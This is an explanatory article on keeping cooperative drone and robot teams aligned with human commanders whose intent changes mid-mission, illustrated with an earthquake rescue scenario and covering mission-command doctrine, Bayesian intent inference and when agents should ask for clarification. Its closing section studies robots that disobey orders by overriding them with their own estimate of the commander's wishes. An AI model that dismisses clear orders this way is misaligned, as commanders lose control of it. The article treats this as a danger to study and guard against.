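# Aligning cooperative agent teams with human commanders whose intent shifts mid-mission

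## What is a commander's intent, and in what ways can it change during a mission?

An agent team is a group of AI agents, such as drones, ground robots or software programs, that share one goal and depend on each other's actions. In defence and disaster response, the team works for a commander, who has the authority to set the mission's purpose and limits. The commander might be an army officer or the coordinator of a rescue operation. Aligning the team with its commander means getting every agent to act on what the commander wants. This is difficult even when the commander wants the same thing throughout the mission. Often, though, commanders learn new facts or receive new orders and change what the team is supposed to achieve, sometimes in a brief, hurried message over a poor radio link.

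Suppose a rescue coordinator sends six drones and two ground robots to search for survivors in a town hit by an earthquake. The drones split the town into numbered sectors and sweep them with thermal cameras. The ground robots search under the rubble wherever a drone has detected heat. Two hours later, the hospital in sector 7 is running out of dressings and blood, and debris blocks the road to it. The coordinator says, "All units, get the medical supplies to the hospital in sector 7." One drone is hovering over a heat signal that may be a person. Two others are behind a hill and have not received the message. The ground robots can carry far more than the drones but need forty minutes to get there. What each machine should do next depends on what the coordinator is trying to achieve, and the order states only part of that.

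### Intent and orders

The U.S. Army's command and control manual, *Mission Command* (2019), defines the commander's intent as a short, clear statement of an operation's purpose and end state, the conditions that should hold when the operation is over. The commander writes it personally, delivers it face to face if possible, and keeps it brief enough for soldiers two levels down to remember. It can also name key tasks, which the force as a whole must do, such as holding a piece of ground. The intent should enable subordinates to reach the result without further orders when the plan stops working. The manual defines an order as any spoken, written or signalled communication that conveys instructions from a superior to a subordinate.

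The Army uses "intent" to mean the commander's statement of purpose and end state. With agent teams, the word is more useful for the purpose and end state themselves, because a commander can have a new purpose for several minutes before stating it, and may never state all of it. An order is then more or less complete evidence of the intent.

A machine can carry out an order exactly and still fail to achieve its purpose. Suppose the coordinator sends a ground robot to deliver crates of dressings to the hospital's main entrance. The walls have cracked, and the staff have moved every patient into tents in the car park at the back. The robot sets down its crates at the empty entrance, logs the delivery and leaves, while the surgeons run out of dressings. A human porter would have seen the tents and taken the crates there.

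### Mission command

Armies faced this problem with human subordinates long before there were robots, and many Western armies have adopted mission command as their answer, at least on paper. The commander states the purpose and the limits, and subordinates choose the means. The U.S. Army asks commanders to write "mission orders", which describe the results to attain but not how to attain them. The main reason is that the person on the spot often knows more about what is happening than headquarters does, and no headquarters can keep up with every decision that a battle requires. How much freedom a subordinate gets depends on the risk, the unit's training, and how tightly its actions have to fit with everyone else's. For example, commanders closely control the landing phase of an air assault because it needs exact timing, but they give subordinates much more freedom in a pursuit. Commanders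 remain responsible for the outcome, whatever they delegate.

The demanding part for the subordinate is what the Army calls disciplined initiative. Subordinates follow their orders until they realise that the orders no longer suit the situation. Then they act on their own judgement to achieve the intent, and report when they can. The Army makes this a duty. Before acting, subordinates weigh whether the action furthers the higher commander's intent and whether its benefit outweighs the risk of throwing the rest of the operation out of step. If there is time, they contact the commander first. If there is no link, or the opportunity will be gone in minutes, they must depart from their orders, and if they are unsure whether to call or to act, they should act, provided they can stay inside the intent. (The duty to refuse an unlawful order is a separate matter.)

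One of the Army's examples is the airborne assault on Sicily in July 1943. Winds of up to 40 knots blew the 3,400 paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small bands of them cut communication lines, blocked roads and attacked any enemy positions they came across. The most exaggerated German reports put their numbers at ten times the true figure. The paratroopers could not carry out their original plan, but they could still act usefully because they knew the drop was meant to form a buffer ahead of the troops landing by sea.

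Historians doubt that armies have practised mission command (in German, *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics") as consistently as they endorse it. The Army traces the idea to the Prussian reforms after Napoleon's victory at Jena in 1806, and to Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, who thought no plan was reliable beyond the first clash with the enemy's main force. The historian David Stahel's *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)* puts the start later, in an order of December 1858 in which the Prince Regent told his generals to oppose premature intervention by superiors. Opponents wanted standard procedures for everyone because they doubted, reasonably, that an infantry attack with modern rifles could hold together if every junior officer improvised. The field manual of 1888 favoured independence, but the dispute continued until the drill regulations of 1906.

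Those regulations settled only the theory. Stahel reports that Marco Sigg, who studied German command from the wars of unification to 1945, concluded that independent action at the lower levels was the exception. In 1944 the head of training for a reserve army wrote of 5 per cent deviation from orders and 95 per cent adherence. In Task & Purpose's *Don’t Believe All Those Stories About The Germans And Mission Command*, Jonathan Boff argues that mission command in the First World War may have worked for platoon and company commanders but was a fiction from the division upwards. By the end of the war, he writes, General Ludendorff at Supreme Headquarters was telling front-line divisions where to place individual anti-tank batteries.

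According to Sigg, better radio and a habit of leading from the front let senior officers in the Second World War direct their subordinates closely, so the subordinates had less room and less need for independence. The same is true of a drone with a good link, since the commander can simply tell it what to do next. Knowing the intent is useful when the link fails. Sigg also found the opposite fault higher up, where commanders went well beyond their orders, and Stahel notes that some presented the operation they preferred as obedience to the order "to destroy the enemy". An agent with wide freedom to interpret a broad purpose could go wrong in much the same way, and its reasoning would still appear to follow the order.

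Doctrine is also limited because disciplined initiative deals with a situation that changes while the purpose stays the same. The paratroopers in Sicily, for example, had lost their plan but kept their intent. An intent shift is a change, during the mission, in the purpose, priorities or limits that the commander wants the team to follow. After such a shift, the town looks the same and every search order still makes sense on its own. A subordinate who does not know about the shift falls back on the intent as last stated, and more initiative only takes that subordinate further from what the commander now wants. An agent is acting on stale intent when a goal or limit that the commander has replaced or withdrawn still shapes what the agent does.

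Some military writing treats a commander's change of mind mainly as something to avoid. *Commander's Intent*, a translated text on how to write orders, recommends issuing every order in war as if no revision will ever arrive, and wording it so that it stays valid in spirit as the fight develops. It cites the old French maxim "order, counter-order, disorder". This is sound drafting advice that reduces the number of shifts a team has to absorb, but it does little for a coordinator who has to change plans because a hospital has just run out of blood.

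### When the subordinate is a machine

Mission command relies on things that soldiers share before any order arrives, such as schooling, a professional language and months of training together. A robot has only what its designers gave it. It acts by a policy, a rule that determines what it does next from what it observes. For example, a policy might make the robot turn left when it has a particular camera image, battery level and message. Designers can write a policy by hand or produce it by trial and error. To use trial and error, they define a reward, a number that goes up when the robot does something they want, and training adjusts the policy until the robot collects a lot of reward.

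For a search drone, the reward might be one point per survivor located, minus a little for each minute in the air. The designers choose this reward months before the mission, guessing what some commander will want. They use it to train a policy, and the drone usually flies with the finished policy and no longer uses the reward. When the coordinator decides that the hospital matters more, the drone doesn't respond unless the designers built the policy to take the coordinator's messages as input and act on them.

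Kott and Alberts (2017) wrote in *How do you Command an Army of Intelligent Things?* that commanders tend to be vague about their intent and leave many of their assumptions unspoken. Robots and software agents, however, need formal, specific goals and priorities, which people would find "difficult and infuriating" to supply. Human subordinates can interpret a vague order flexibly if their organisation lets them, but Kott and Alberts thought machines could not yet do that or understand unstated preferences. They did expect machines to be better than people at dropping a past decision when the situation called for a new one, because machines face fewer psychological barriers.

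*Distill* (2026), a paper on how people give tasks to robots, describes natural language as imprecise and ambiguous, and notes that people talk to robots differently from how they talk to each other. But language models can now read ordinary speech, so a commander no longer has to write the formal version of an order. *Distill* cites work in which robots infer what a user meant from a free-form request or clear up the ambiguity in dialogue.

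Something still has to produce it, though, and in recent systems that job has passed to the model. In *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (2026), an operator speaks to a group of drones in fairly free language, and the software turns each utterance into a record with four parts:

c = (i, t, p, k)

Here i is the action, t is the drone or team that should perform it, p holds any details such as a location or camera type, and k is the model's confidence in its reading, between 0 and 1. "Drone one, take a look at the school" would become something like (INSPECT, drone one, school, 0.9). The action must come from a fixed list of 13, and the software labels an unclear one UNKNOWN. It also rejects any action the drone cannot currently perform, such as landing when it is not in the air.

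The paper calls i "operational intent", but i holds the name of an action, and the record has no field for the reason. Suppose the coordinator says, "Take a look at the school, the hospital may have to move its patients there." The second half of that sentence is the commander's intent, and the record has no obvious place for it. The drone would inspect the school, probably for survivors, when the coordinator wanted to know whether the roof was sound.

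Closed lists are useful mainly because they limit the damage a misheard order can do. *CommandSwarm* (2026) takes a similar approach with longer plans. A filter screens each spoken or typed order for safety, a language model turns the order into a behaviour tree (a branching plan of conditions and actions), and a checker compares the tree with a closed set of things the swarm can do.

*Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (2025) uses a language model to interpret a human coordinator's instructions throughout the mission. In an example with two drones and two ground robots, the model converts what the coordinator says into structured updates, such as a new task, an obstacle or a change of priority. A new task enters the next round of allocation without interrupting robots already at work. This is the right behaviour for an extra delivery, but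 if the coordinator had abandoned the whole purpose those robots were serving, they would be finishing work that nobody needs.

Evidence from language-model agents suggests that machines do not easily let go of past decisions. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested agents built on six strong models with users who changed a web task halfway through, and even capable agents often kept working from outdated assumptions.

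So Kott and Alberts's argument still holds in a narrower form. People are still vague, the vehicles in these systems still run on exact instructions, and a language model now translates between them. The drawback is that a commander who just talks may never see how the model filled in the gaps. Commanders who had to spell out their goals formally would at least have seen the formal version, and Kott and Alberts expected machines to flag any inconsistency in it.

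### The American programmes

On 13 January, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, DIU (2026), launched the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, offering up to $100 million in prizes. An orchestrator is an agent or program that divides a task among other agents and passes instructions to them. This one should take a commander's intent, given by voice, text or touch, and translate it into actions that a fleet of vehicles can carry out. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directs the Group, asked for "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", which is close to a definition of intent.

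Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) quotes sample orders from the guidance for bidders. One puts five craft into a named formation, which a vehicle can do without understanding the order's purpose. Another tells the vehicles to hold position and save battery until further tasking, unless a threat crosses a certain line. That order doesn't define a threat or say how to respond to one, so a vehicle needs some understanding of its purpose. The guidance also requires the orchestrator to work with intermittent communications and to give operators a realistic picture of what contact they have, "preventing false assumptions of control". In the earthquake, the coordinator would be making such an assumption if they thought eight machines had turned towards the hospital when only six had.

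The programme is still running. In a 19 November announcement relayed by Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026), the department said that the software lets a single operator direct a mixed fleet and that it will publish the challenge's results when the challenge is complete. Between the two dates, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth unveiled a new Autonomous Warfare Command for the military's drone operations (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

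The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes Agent Network, announced in June 2026, as a team of software agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The department says that the network does not select or strike targets autonomously, that commanders remain in charge of every decision, and that development will include rigorous testing. Even when commanders make every decision, agents that choose which findings to show them rely on an estimate of what they want. If that estimate is out of date, a commander may be choosing from the wrong options. Neither DIU's launch statement nor the Agent Network release covers what the agents should do when the commander's purpose changes mid-mission.

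### Five cases

"The commander changed the order" can describe several situations that call for different responses. *When Users Change Their Mind* separates three kinds of interruption, in which the user adds, revises or retracts a requirement. Missions need two more categories, one for a change in the purpose itself and one for an order that is ambiguous even though the commander's wishes have not changed. A newly blocked road falls outside all of these and is covered by disciplined initiative, because the situation has changed but the commander's wishes have not.

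| Case | What the coordinator might say | What it means for the team | A likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement added | "Keep searching, and photograph every bridge you pass." | The plan grows and the old parts stay valid | Dropping old work to do the new |
| Requirement revised | "Report every five minutes from now on. Half an hour is too long." | A new value replaces the old one | Keeping the old value |
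| Requirement withdrawn | "The gas is off. You can fly over the gasworks again." | A limit disappears and nothing takes its place | Obeying the dead limit |
| Purpose changed | "We're done searching. The hospital has to stay open tonight." | Most tasks lose their reason, and the team needs new ones | Finishing search tasks because they are still on the list |
| Order ambiguous, intent constant | "Send the closest two to the hospital." | The commander wants what he or she wanted before, and the team has to find out what the order means | Picking one reading and treating it as certain |

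Additions, revisions, withdrawals and changes of purpose are all intent shifts. Ambiguity is a different problem, because the coordinator already knows what they mean. For example, "the closest two" might mean the two closest to the hospital or to the supply depot, and context or a quick question will usually settle which.

Withdrawn requirements are easy to overlook because, unlike added ones, they give the agent nothing new to do. Plans that the agent made under the old limit stay in force, so a drone that had plotted a route around the gasworks will keep taking the longer route unless something prompts it to plan again. The team may also have to undo finished work. If the coordinator cancels a delivery after the crates are on the ground, the team may need to retrieve them as well as delete the task.

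A change of purpose is harder to handle because the commander rarely lists what else should change. Earlier in the day, the coordinator had told the drones to fly slowly, so that their cameras could pick out heat signatures, and to keep away from the helicopter landing site. The new order to carry supplies mentions neither instruction. The drones no longer need to fly slowly, since that was for the search, but they should still avoid the landing site to protect the helicopter crews. An agent can work this out only if it knows the reason for each instruction, which is probably the best practical argument for giving machines reasons along with their orders.

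The same radio order can fit several of these cases. "All units, get the medical supplies to the hospital in sector 7" might add a delivery to a search that continues, end the search, or be a loosely worded order from a coordinator who never meant to include the drone hovering over a possible survivor in the rubble. An agent that mistakes an added task for a change of purpose abandons the possible survivor, while one that makes the reverse mistake keeps searching and delays the delivery. If the eight agents interpret the order differently, or if two of them never hear it, some will act on the new order and others on the old one.

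## How can agents work out what a commander wants, and notice when it has changed?

The eight machines in the earthquake each have to work out what the coordinator meant by the order to take medical supplies to the hospital. They cannot observe the coordinator's purpose, so they estimate it from the wording of the order, earlier orders, and whatever knowledge of rescue work their designers gave them. Estimating a person's goal from such evidence is called intent inference. Most methods express the estimate as probabilities, because an order usually fits more than one goal and the agent needs a measure of how reliable its estimate is.

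### From an order to a goal

The agent starts with a list of candidate goals. Two will do here: search, meaning that the coordinator still wants the team to look for survivors, and delivery, meaning that the hospital now comes first. The agent gives each goal a prior, which is its probability before the order arrives. It also needs a likelihood for each goal, the probability that a coordinator with that goal would give this particular order. Bayes' rule combines them:

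P(goal | order) = P(order | goal) × P(goal) / P(order)

The denominator is the same for every goal, so the agent can multiply each prior by its likelihood and scale the results to add up to 1. Suppose a coordinator who wants delivery would give the hospital order with probability 0.9, and one who wants search would give it with probability 0.05, through a slip of the tongue or a garbled message. An agent with no idea which goal to expect would start from 0.5 for each. The products are 0.45 and 0.025, so the probability of delivery is about 0.95. This posterior becomes the prior for the next order. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) applies the same rule to a robot that watches a person walk and infers, step by step, which of several tasks the person is heading for.

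An agent's prior over the commander's possible goals matters most when the agent has heard few orders. Bayesian models usually start with every goal equally likely, according to *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (2024), which compared such models with people's judgements. A rescue team can start with a better prior because its briefing states the mission's purpose.

An incomplete list of goals can cause more trouble than a poor prior, because Bayes' rule divides probability only among the goals on the list. Suppose the coordinator wants to evacuate the hospital, which is not on the list, and gives an order with a likelihood of 0.001 under delivery and 0.00001 under search. An agent that began with equal probability on those two goals would become 99% sure of delivery, even though a coordinator who wanted a delivery would very rarely give that order. Designers can guard against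 this by having the agent treat an order that is improbable under every listed goal as a reason to ask the coordinator.

### How likely each order is

The likelihood is the hardest part to supply, because it amounts to a model of the commander. The usual choice is the noisily rational model, in which people tend to give the orders that serve their goal best but sometimes give worse ones:

P(order | goal) ∝ exp(Q(order, goal) / β)

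Q is the total reward that someone with that goal can expect if the robot obeys the order and then acts as well as possible. The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and β sets the amount of noise. The model commander always gives the best order as β approaches 0, and the orders become random as β grows.

The figures in the example could come from this formula. Suppose β is 2 and the coordinator can give only two orders, "keep searching" and the hospital order. If the coordinator wants search, "keep searching" is worth 6 points more, and the formula gives the hospital order a probability of about 0.05. If the coordinator wants delivery, the hospital order is worth 4.4 points more, and its probability is 0.9. With β at 10, a coordinator who wanted search would still give the hospital order about a third of the time, so the agent would learn little from it.

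Three lines of research use models like this, and they overlap considerably. One is inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates a reward from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds the behaviour that earns a given reward. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) treats a person's orders as the behaviour. It models the reward as a weighted sum of features, and the robot has to estimate the weights. In the earthquake, the features might be survivors located, crates delivered and battery used. This model suits a commander who cares about several things at once and changes how much each one matters.

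Bayesian inverse planning infers a person's goal by working out which goal would lead a sensible planner to act as they did. The standard reference is *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009). (Their β works the other way round, so a higher value means less noise.) Goal recognition is the general name for picking a person's goal from a list after watching some of their actions, with or without Bayes' rule.

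The noisily rational model has weaknesses that matter on a radio net. It assumes serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones, but static can turn "sector 7" into "sector 11" whatever the consequences. It also treats a bad order as a random departure from a good one, when the commander may not have thought far enough ahead. For example, a coordinator who wants the ground robots to reach a hospital might send them down a street that a collapsed bridge blocks further on. An agent that assumes good planning could take that choice as evidence that the coordinator did not want them to reach the hospital.

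*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) models people as having limited planning ability, so their goals can be inferred even when their plans fail. In a pilot with eight participants and ten recorded paths, six of which were inefficient or failed, the model's goal estimates matched the participants' more closely than a standard Bayesian method's did.

Inferring a commander's goal from spoken orders requires the probability of every possible sentence under every goal, which was impractical to work out before language models. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) uses a language model to estimate how likely each utterance is under each goal, then combines these estimates with inverse planning from the person's actions. For example, a coordinator who says "take those over there" while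 driving towards the hospital gives evidence of the goal through both words and actions. In simulated puzzles and household tasks, the combination identified goals much more accurately than a system that followed instructions literally or one that watched actions alone.

### How much an order leaves unsaid

*Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (Holder, 2017), a report for the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, sorts orders into seven types, ranked mainly by how much interpretation and unstated knowledge a robot needs to comply. The table gives an example of each type from the earthquake.

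| Type | Example | What the robot has to know or work out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic command | "Drone two, fly to the school and watch." | A map and a route |
| 2. Ambiguous reference | "Go behind the parked lorry." | Which lorry, and behind it from whose point of view |
| 3. Performance condition | "Go in quietly, we're listening for voices." | What makes noise, and how far it carries |
| 4. Tasks left open | "Check the hospital road before the ambulances leave." | What endangers an ambulance, and where to look for it |
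| 5. Adapting the assignment | The same order, but the drone finds an injured person on the way | Which tasks outrank which, and what stage the mission has reached |
| 6. Several people | The coordinator and a fire officer both talk to the drone | Whose requests count, and which building each of them means |
| 7. No regular input | "Keep the hospital supplied until morning." | The end state, the risks, and how to choose its own tasks |

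Holder argues that a real test of intent begins only at type 4, because before that, someone still tells the robot exactly what to do. Robots may ask for clarification at any level, but they first have to recognise that something is unclear.

The hospital order sounds like type 1, but for the drone above the possible survivor it is at least type 5, because the drone has to know whether the delivery takes priority over helping someone who may be under the rubble. Type 5 covers changes in the situation, as disciplined initiative does, but no type on the scale covers a commander who changes the purpose.

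People find the upper half of the scale hard too. Holder describes a field experiment by Lawrence Shattuck in which battalion commanders wrote orders with a statement of intent, and their company commanders then had to respond to an unexpected event. The battalion commanders judged that the response matched their intent in only 17 of 32 cases, and six of the matches were poor. How long the two officers had worked together made no significant difference. Some pairs disagreed about what "delay" meant. An agent that read its commander correctly nine times in ten would do better than these officers, though the comparison is rough because the experiment tested judgement as well as understanding.

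Commanders can make their intent easier to infer by stating their priorities. Holder cites a 2007 study by Jennifer Winner and colleagues, who compared intent statements that prescribed courses of action with ones that set out priorities, such as how to trade risk against cost. Subordinates who received the priorities interpreted the intent more similarly and adapted better. In the earthquake, "the hospital comes before new searches, but nobody leaves a person they have found" would guide agents in more situations than a list of waypoints.

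Commanders also care about how the team does the work, which most research leaves out. In the U.S. Air Force dissertation *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams*, Schneider (2020) tested whether software could estimate how people operating simulated remotely piloted aircraft ranked qualities of the work as the situation changed. The estimates were acceptably accurate by the study's own rule of thumb. Schneider also criticises earlier military "associate" systems, which inferred a pilot's goals with Bayesian graphs. Operators could not see into the graph, so it was hard for them to correct the system's wrong estimates.

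### When the goal can change

The calculation so far assumes that the commander has one goal throughout, which the agent gradually learns. Many models make this assumption. In Milli and colleagues' model, for instance, the reward weights never change. After two hours of search orders, such an agent has good reason to be confident about the goal, but that confidence becomes a problem when the commander's intent shifts.

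Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the goal is search when the hospital order arrives. As before, the likelihood of the order is 0.9 under delivery and 0.05 under search. If the agent assumes the goal is fixed, multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 for delivery and 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495 for search. The probability of delivery rises only from 0.01 to about 0.15, and the agent concludes that the order was probably a mistake.

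Now let the goal switch with probability 0.1 between one order and the next. Before it considers the new order, the agent updates its prior to allow for a switch:

P(delivery) = 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.108

The first term covers a coordinator who wanted delivery all along, and the second covers one who wanted search but has switched to delivery. The products become 0.108 × 0.9 = 0.0972 for delivery and 0.892 × 0.05 = 0.0446 for search, so the probability of delivery rises to about 0.69. The agent now rates a change of purpose as more likely than a slip, even though the coordinator's words and the agent's assumptions about how coordinators talk are the same as before.

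The difference between the two agents grows as the mission goes on. Suppose each search order is also 18 times as likely under search as under delivery. A fixed-goal agent that has heard ten search orders would need ten hospital orders to become undecided again. The agent that allows for switching never becomes more than a little over 99% sure, however many search orders it hears, so one or two contrary orders can always change its estimate.

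A high switch rate may not be the safest choice. The table shows what the same agent would conclude from the hospital order at different rates.

| Chance that the goal switches between orders | Probability of delivery after the hospital order |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.01 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 |

If the agent assumes a 0.5 chance that the goal changes between orders, it ignores everything it learned before the latest one. On these figures, a coordinator who still wants search will say something that sounds like the hospital order one time in twenty, and each time the agent will be 95% sure that the mission has changed. If the assumed chance is 0.1, the same slip leaves the agent leaning towards delivery but unsure, and another search order lowers the probability of delivery to about 0.09. That doubt gives the agent a reason to check with the coordinator before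 it abandons the search.

The right rate is how often commanders on that kind of mission change their minds, which designers could estimate from logs of exercises and past operations. The rate can vary during a mission. If the agent has just heard the hospital report that it is out of blood, the commander is much more likely to change purpose than ten minutes earlier.

A confirmed order helps at any switch rate because it is stronger evidence of what the coordinator wants. Holder lists repeating the words back and paraphrasing them among the ways listeners show that they have understood. Suppose the drone reads back an order to deliver and the coordinator confirms it. If the coordinator actually wants search, this requires a slip or a garble followed by a mistaken confirmation. If the probability of both is 0.001, and the probability of a confirmed delivery order when the coordinator does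 want delivery is still about 0.9, the fixed-goal agent reaches a probability of 0.90 that the coordinator wants delivery, and the agent with a switch rate of 0.1 reaches 0.99.

Repeating an order word for word guards only against mishearing. If the drone instead says what it will do, such as "I will leave the heat signal in sector 3 and collect supplies," the coordinator can also catch a misunderstanding.

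### Studies of people who change their goals

Baker and colleagues tested whether people allow for changes of goal when they interpret what others do. Sixteen volunteers watched a dot move through a simple maze towards one of three marked goals, and rated at various points how likely each goal was. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with the predictions of a model that assumed a fixed goal, and 0.97 with those of a model that allowed the goal to switch. In a second experiment, another sixteen people saw the path first and then judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. The correlations were 0.57 for the fixed-goal model and 0.95 for the switching model. These figures measure how closely the models matched human judgement, not how often anyone was right, since the dot had no goal of its own.

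A much cruder rule, which assumed that the dot wanted whatever it had last moved towards, scored 0.96 and 0.91, so most of the paths gave little reason to prefer the full switching model. Their results differed when the latest move was ambiguous and the earlier path was informative. An order such as "carry on" is similarly ambiguous, because an agent needs the history to interpret it.

A switch probability of 0.25 per move best fit the data from the first experiment, and 0.65 best fit the data from the second. People evidently suspect a change of mind more readily in some tasks than in others.

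Robots also have to act on their estimates. In *I've Changed My Mind*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) tested a robot helping a simulated cook who might switch recipes without saying so, using all 870 ordered pairs of 30 recipes. The robot tracks several subsets of the cook's past actions and concludes that the goal has changed when no known recipe could explain any of them. It then works out which earlier steps still count, favouring those that many recipes share, and chooses actions that would help with many of the remaining possibilities. This makes the cook's next action more likely to reveal the new recipe.

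The method identified the new recipe sooner than a Bayesian filter that allowed for switching, even when the simulated cook made a mistake on one step in ten. The filter relied on a short history and needed a revealing action to detect the change. In a single demonstration on a physical robot, one of the researchers switched from making a berry smoothie to making a fruit parfait. The new method detected the switch when the yogurt went into the glass instead of the blender, while the filter did not detect it until the last step.

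A drone could use both ideas. Its map of blocked streets is as useful for delivery as for search, so the drone should keep the map when it drops the search plan. While it is unsure which task the commander wants, it can do something that helps with both, such as flying towards the supply depot over streets that nobody has searched. However, the method needs a complete list of possible goals and assumes that the two partners take turns, and neither condition is likely to hold in an earthquake.

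False alarms become a serious problem with real people. In *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation*, Huang, Mun and colleagues (2025) had ten participants assemble electrical connectors alongside a robot arm. The system tracked each person's wrist and estimated which part they were reaching for, and whether they wanted to take hold of the arm and guide it. Thirty times a second, it assumed a 0.99 probability that the intention had stayed the same, which makes the chance of no switch over a full second only about 0.74. To avoid reacting to every brief movement, the system did not register that someone was working on a part until the probability had stayed above 0.8 for two seconds.

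Huang and colleagues also added a verification step. When the robot inferred that a person wanted to guide it, it began to approach but kept checking, and it backed off if the person's hand moved elsewhere. In trials where this inference was wrong, the step reduced the person's physical effort from 20.5 to 9.3 joules on average. The margins of error were wide (9.5 and 7.4 joules), so the size of the reduction is uncertain. One participant described the version without verification as unsafe because the robot came over when nobody wanted it to.

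A two-second wait matters little at a workbench, but a commander may give only one order in ten minutes, so the agent cannot wait for sixty more readings. It has to get its second piece of evidence another way, most obviously by asking the commander.

### When a question is worth asking

A clarification request pays when the expected loss from acting on the wrong reading exceeds the cost of asking. To see where this comes from, let p be the probability that the coordinator wants delivery. Let A be the harm done if the agent goes to the hospital when the coordinator wanted search, and B the harm done if it keeps searching when the coordinator wanted delivery. Going has an expected loss of (1 − p) × A, and staying has an expected loss of p × B. Without asking, the best the agent can do is take the smaller of the two. If the coordinator's answer would settle the matter, and getting it costs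 c, the agent should ask when

min[(1 − p) × A, p × B] > c

For the drone above the possible survivor, the probability p that the coordinator wants delivery is 0.69. Leaving a living person could be disastrous, so A, the loss from wrongly going, is set at 100. The drone can carry only a few dressings, so B, the loss from wrongly staying, is set at 20. Going has an expected loss of 31 and staying about 14, so the drone should stay for now, even though the coordinator probably wants delivery. If asking adds a loss of 2, the drone should also ask. With these figures, asking is worthwhile whenever p is between 0.1 and 0.98.

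By contrast, a ground robot idle beside the supply depot only has to drive back if it sets off when it shouldn't, so A might be 2. It carries most of the supplies, so B might be 40. The expected loss from going is about 0.6, less than the loss from asking a question, so the robot should load up and leave.

An answer may leave the agent uncertain, because the coordinator may be vague or the link may be bad. The general version of the rule therefore compares the expected loss of the best action now with the expected loss of the best action after the answer, averaged over the possible answers. The difference is the value of information. *Value of Information* (2026) applies this to language-model agents, which ask the question with the highest value after subtracting a fixed penalty per question, and act once no question's value exceeds the penalty. A question can reduce uncertainty and still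 have no value, as when a drone that can land only on the hospital roof asks which entrance the staff prefer. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that an answer has no positive value as information if it would not change the agent's beliefs, what it has permission to do, or the value of its later actions.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that asks the user a question only if it estimates that asking is better than acting at once. A language model writes several guesses at what the user wants and scores how well each fits the conversation. It then predicts how a user with each intent would answer a question, and estimates how much the answer would improve the agent's action.

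In simulated cooking tasks, the new agent satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the user's unstated preferences, such as one for non-dairy milk. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. An agent that always asked did about six points worse than the new agent.

In the same work, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also let users correct the agent after it had acted in a question-answering task. Their agent then asked fewer questions and needed fewer exchanges overall, because an easy correction can replace an answer. None of the other methods adapted this way. A drone that turns towards the hospital can turn back if the coordinator objects, but it needs to ask before dropping its only medical kit because it cannot get the kit back. The researchers also found that off-the-shelf models asked very few questions when set to reason for longer.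 The models apparently used the extra reasoning to better answer the question as they had first understood it.

Language models played the users in both experiments, although people who checked a sample agreed with the simulated user's verdict on an answer in 72 of 89 cases. The cooking agent also asked all its questions before it started work, and its method looks only one question ahead. A team mid-mission has to ask while it is flying, when the value of an answer keeps changing. A question about which supplies to take is worth much more before the robots load than after they have left. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) notes that decision theory has long predicted such timing effects, and that studies of office work found badly timed interruptions did real harm.

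Whether a question is worth asking also depends on who else needs the coordinator. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's attention. An agent that finds the missing information itself leaves that person free to help with the other tasks, and an agent that asks can keep working until the answer comes. If all eight machines asked about the hospital order separately, the coordinator would have to answer the same question eight times. A single question on behalf of the team takes no more of the coordinator's time than a question from one agent, and the answer improves what all eight do next.

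### Second-guessing plain orders

Commanders could reasonably worry that a machine that estimates what they want will start to correct their orders. Milli and colleagues' work supports part of this worry. They proved that a robot with an accurate model of the person, acting on its best estimate of the person's reward, never does worse on average than a robot that always obeys, and does better whenever the person is not perfectly rational. All of this advantage comes from the times it disobeys. As the robot learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders it would have chosen anyway.

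The proof depends on the model being right. If the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about, the robot disobeys more than it should and can do worse than one that simply obeys. Irrelevant extra features make it more obedient. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend richer models, and approximations that err on the side of obedience. One such approximation ignores the prior and considers only how well each possible reward explains the order. A robot using this method will follow its first order as long as that order is the best choice under some reward the robot considers possible.

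Their model also assumes that what the person wants stays the same. If the robot becomes surer of a fixed goal with every order, it is most likely to dismiss an order as a mistake late in the mission, just when the commander has had time to learn something new. Letting the model account for changes in the goal removes much of this danger, because older orders gradually count for less.

Most of the remaining danger comes from the assumed rate of slips and garbles. The 0.05 in the hospital example was a guess, and it made the fixed-goal agent doubt a clear order. If only one coordinator in ten thousand would give that order by accident, even that agent would be about 99% sure of delivery after hearing it once. Designers who overestimate how often commanders misspeak will build agents that dispute clear orders, so they should measure the error rate on real radio traffic, separately for brief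 and long commands.

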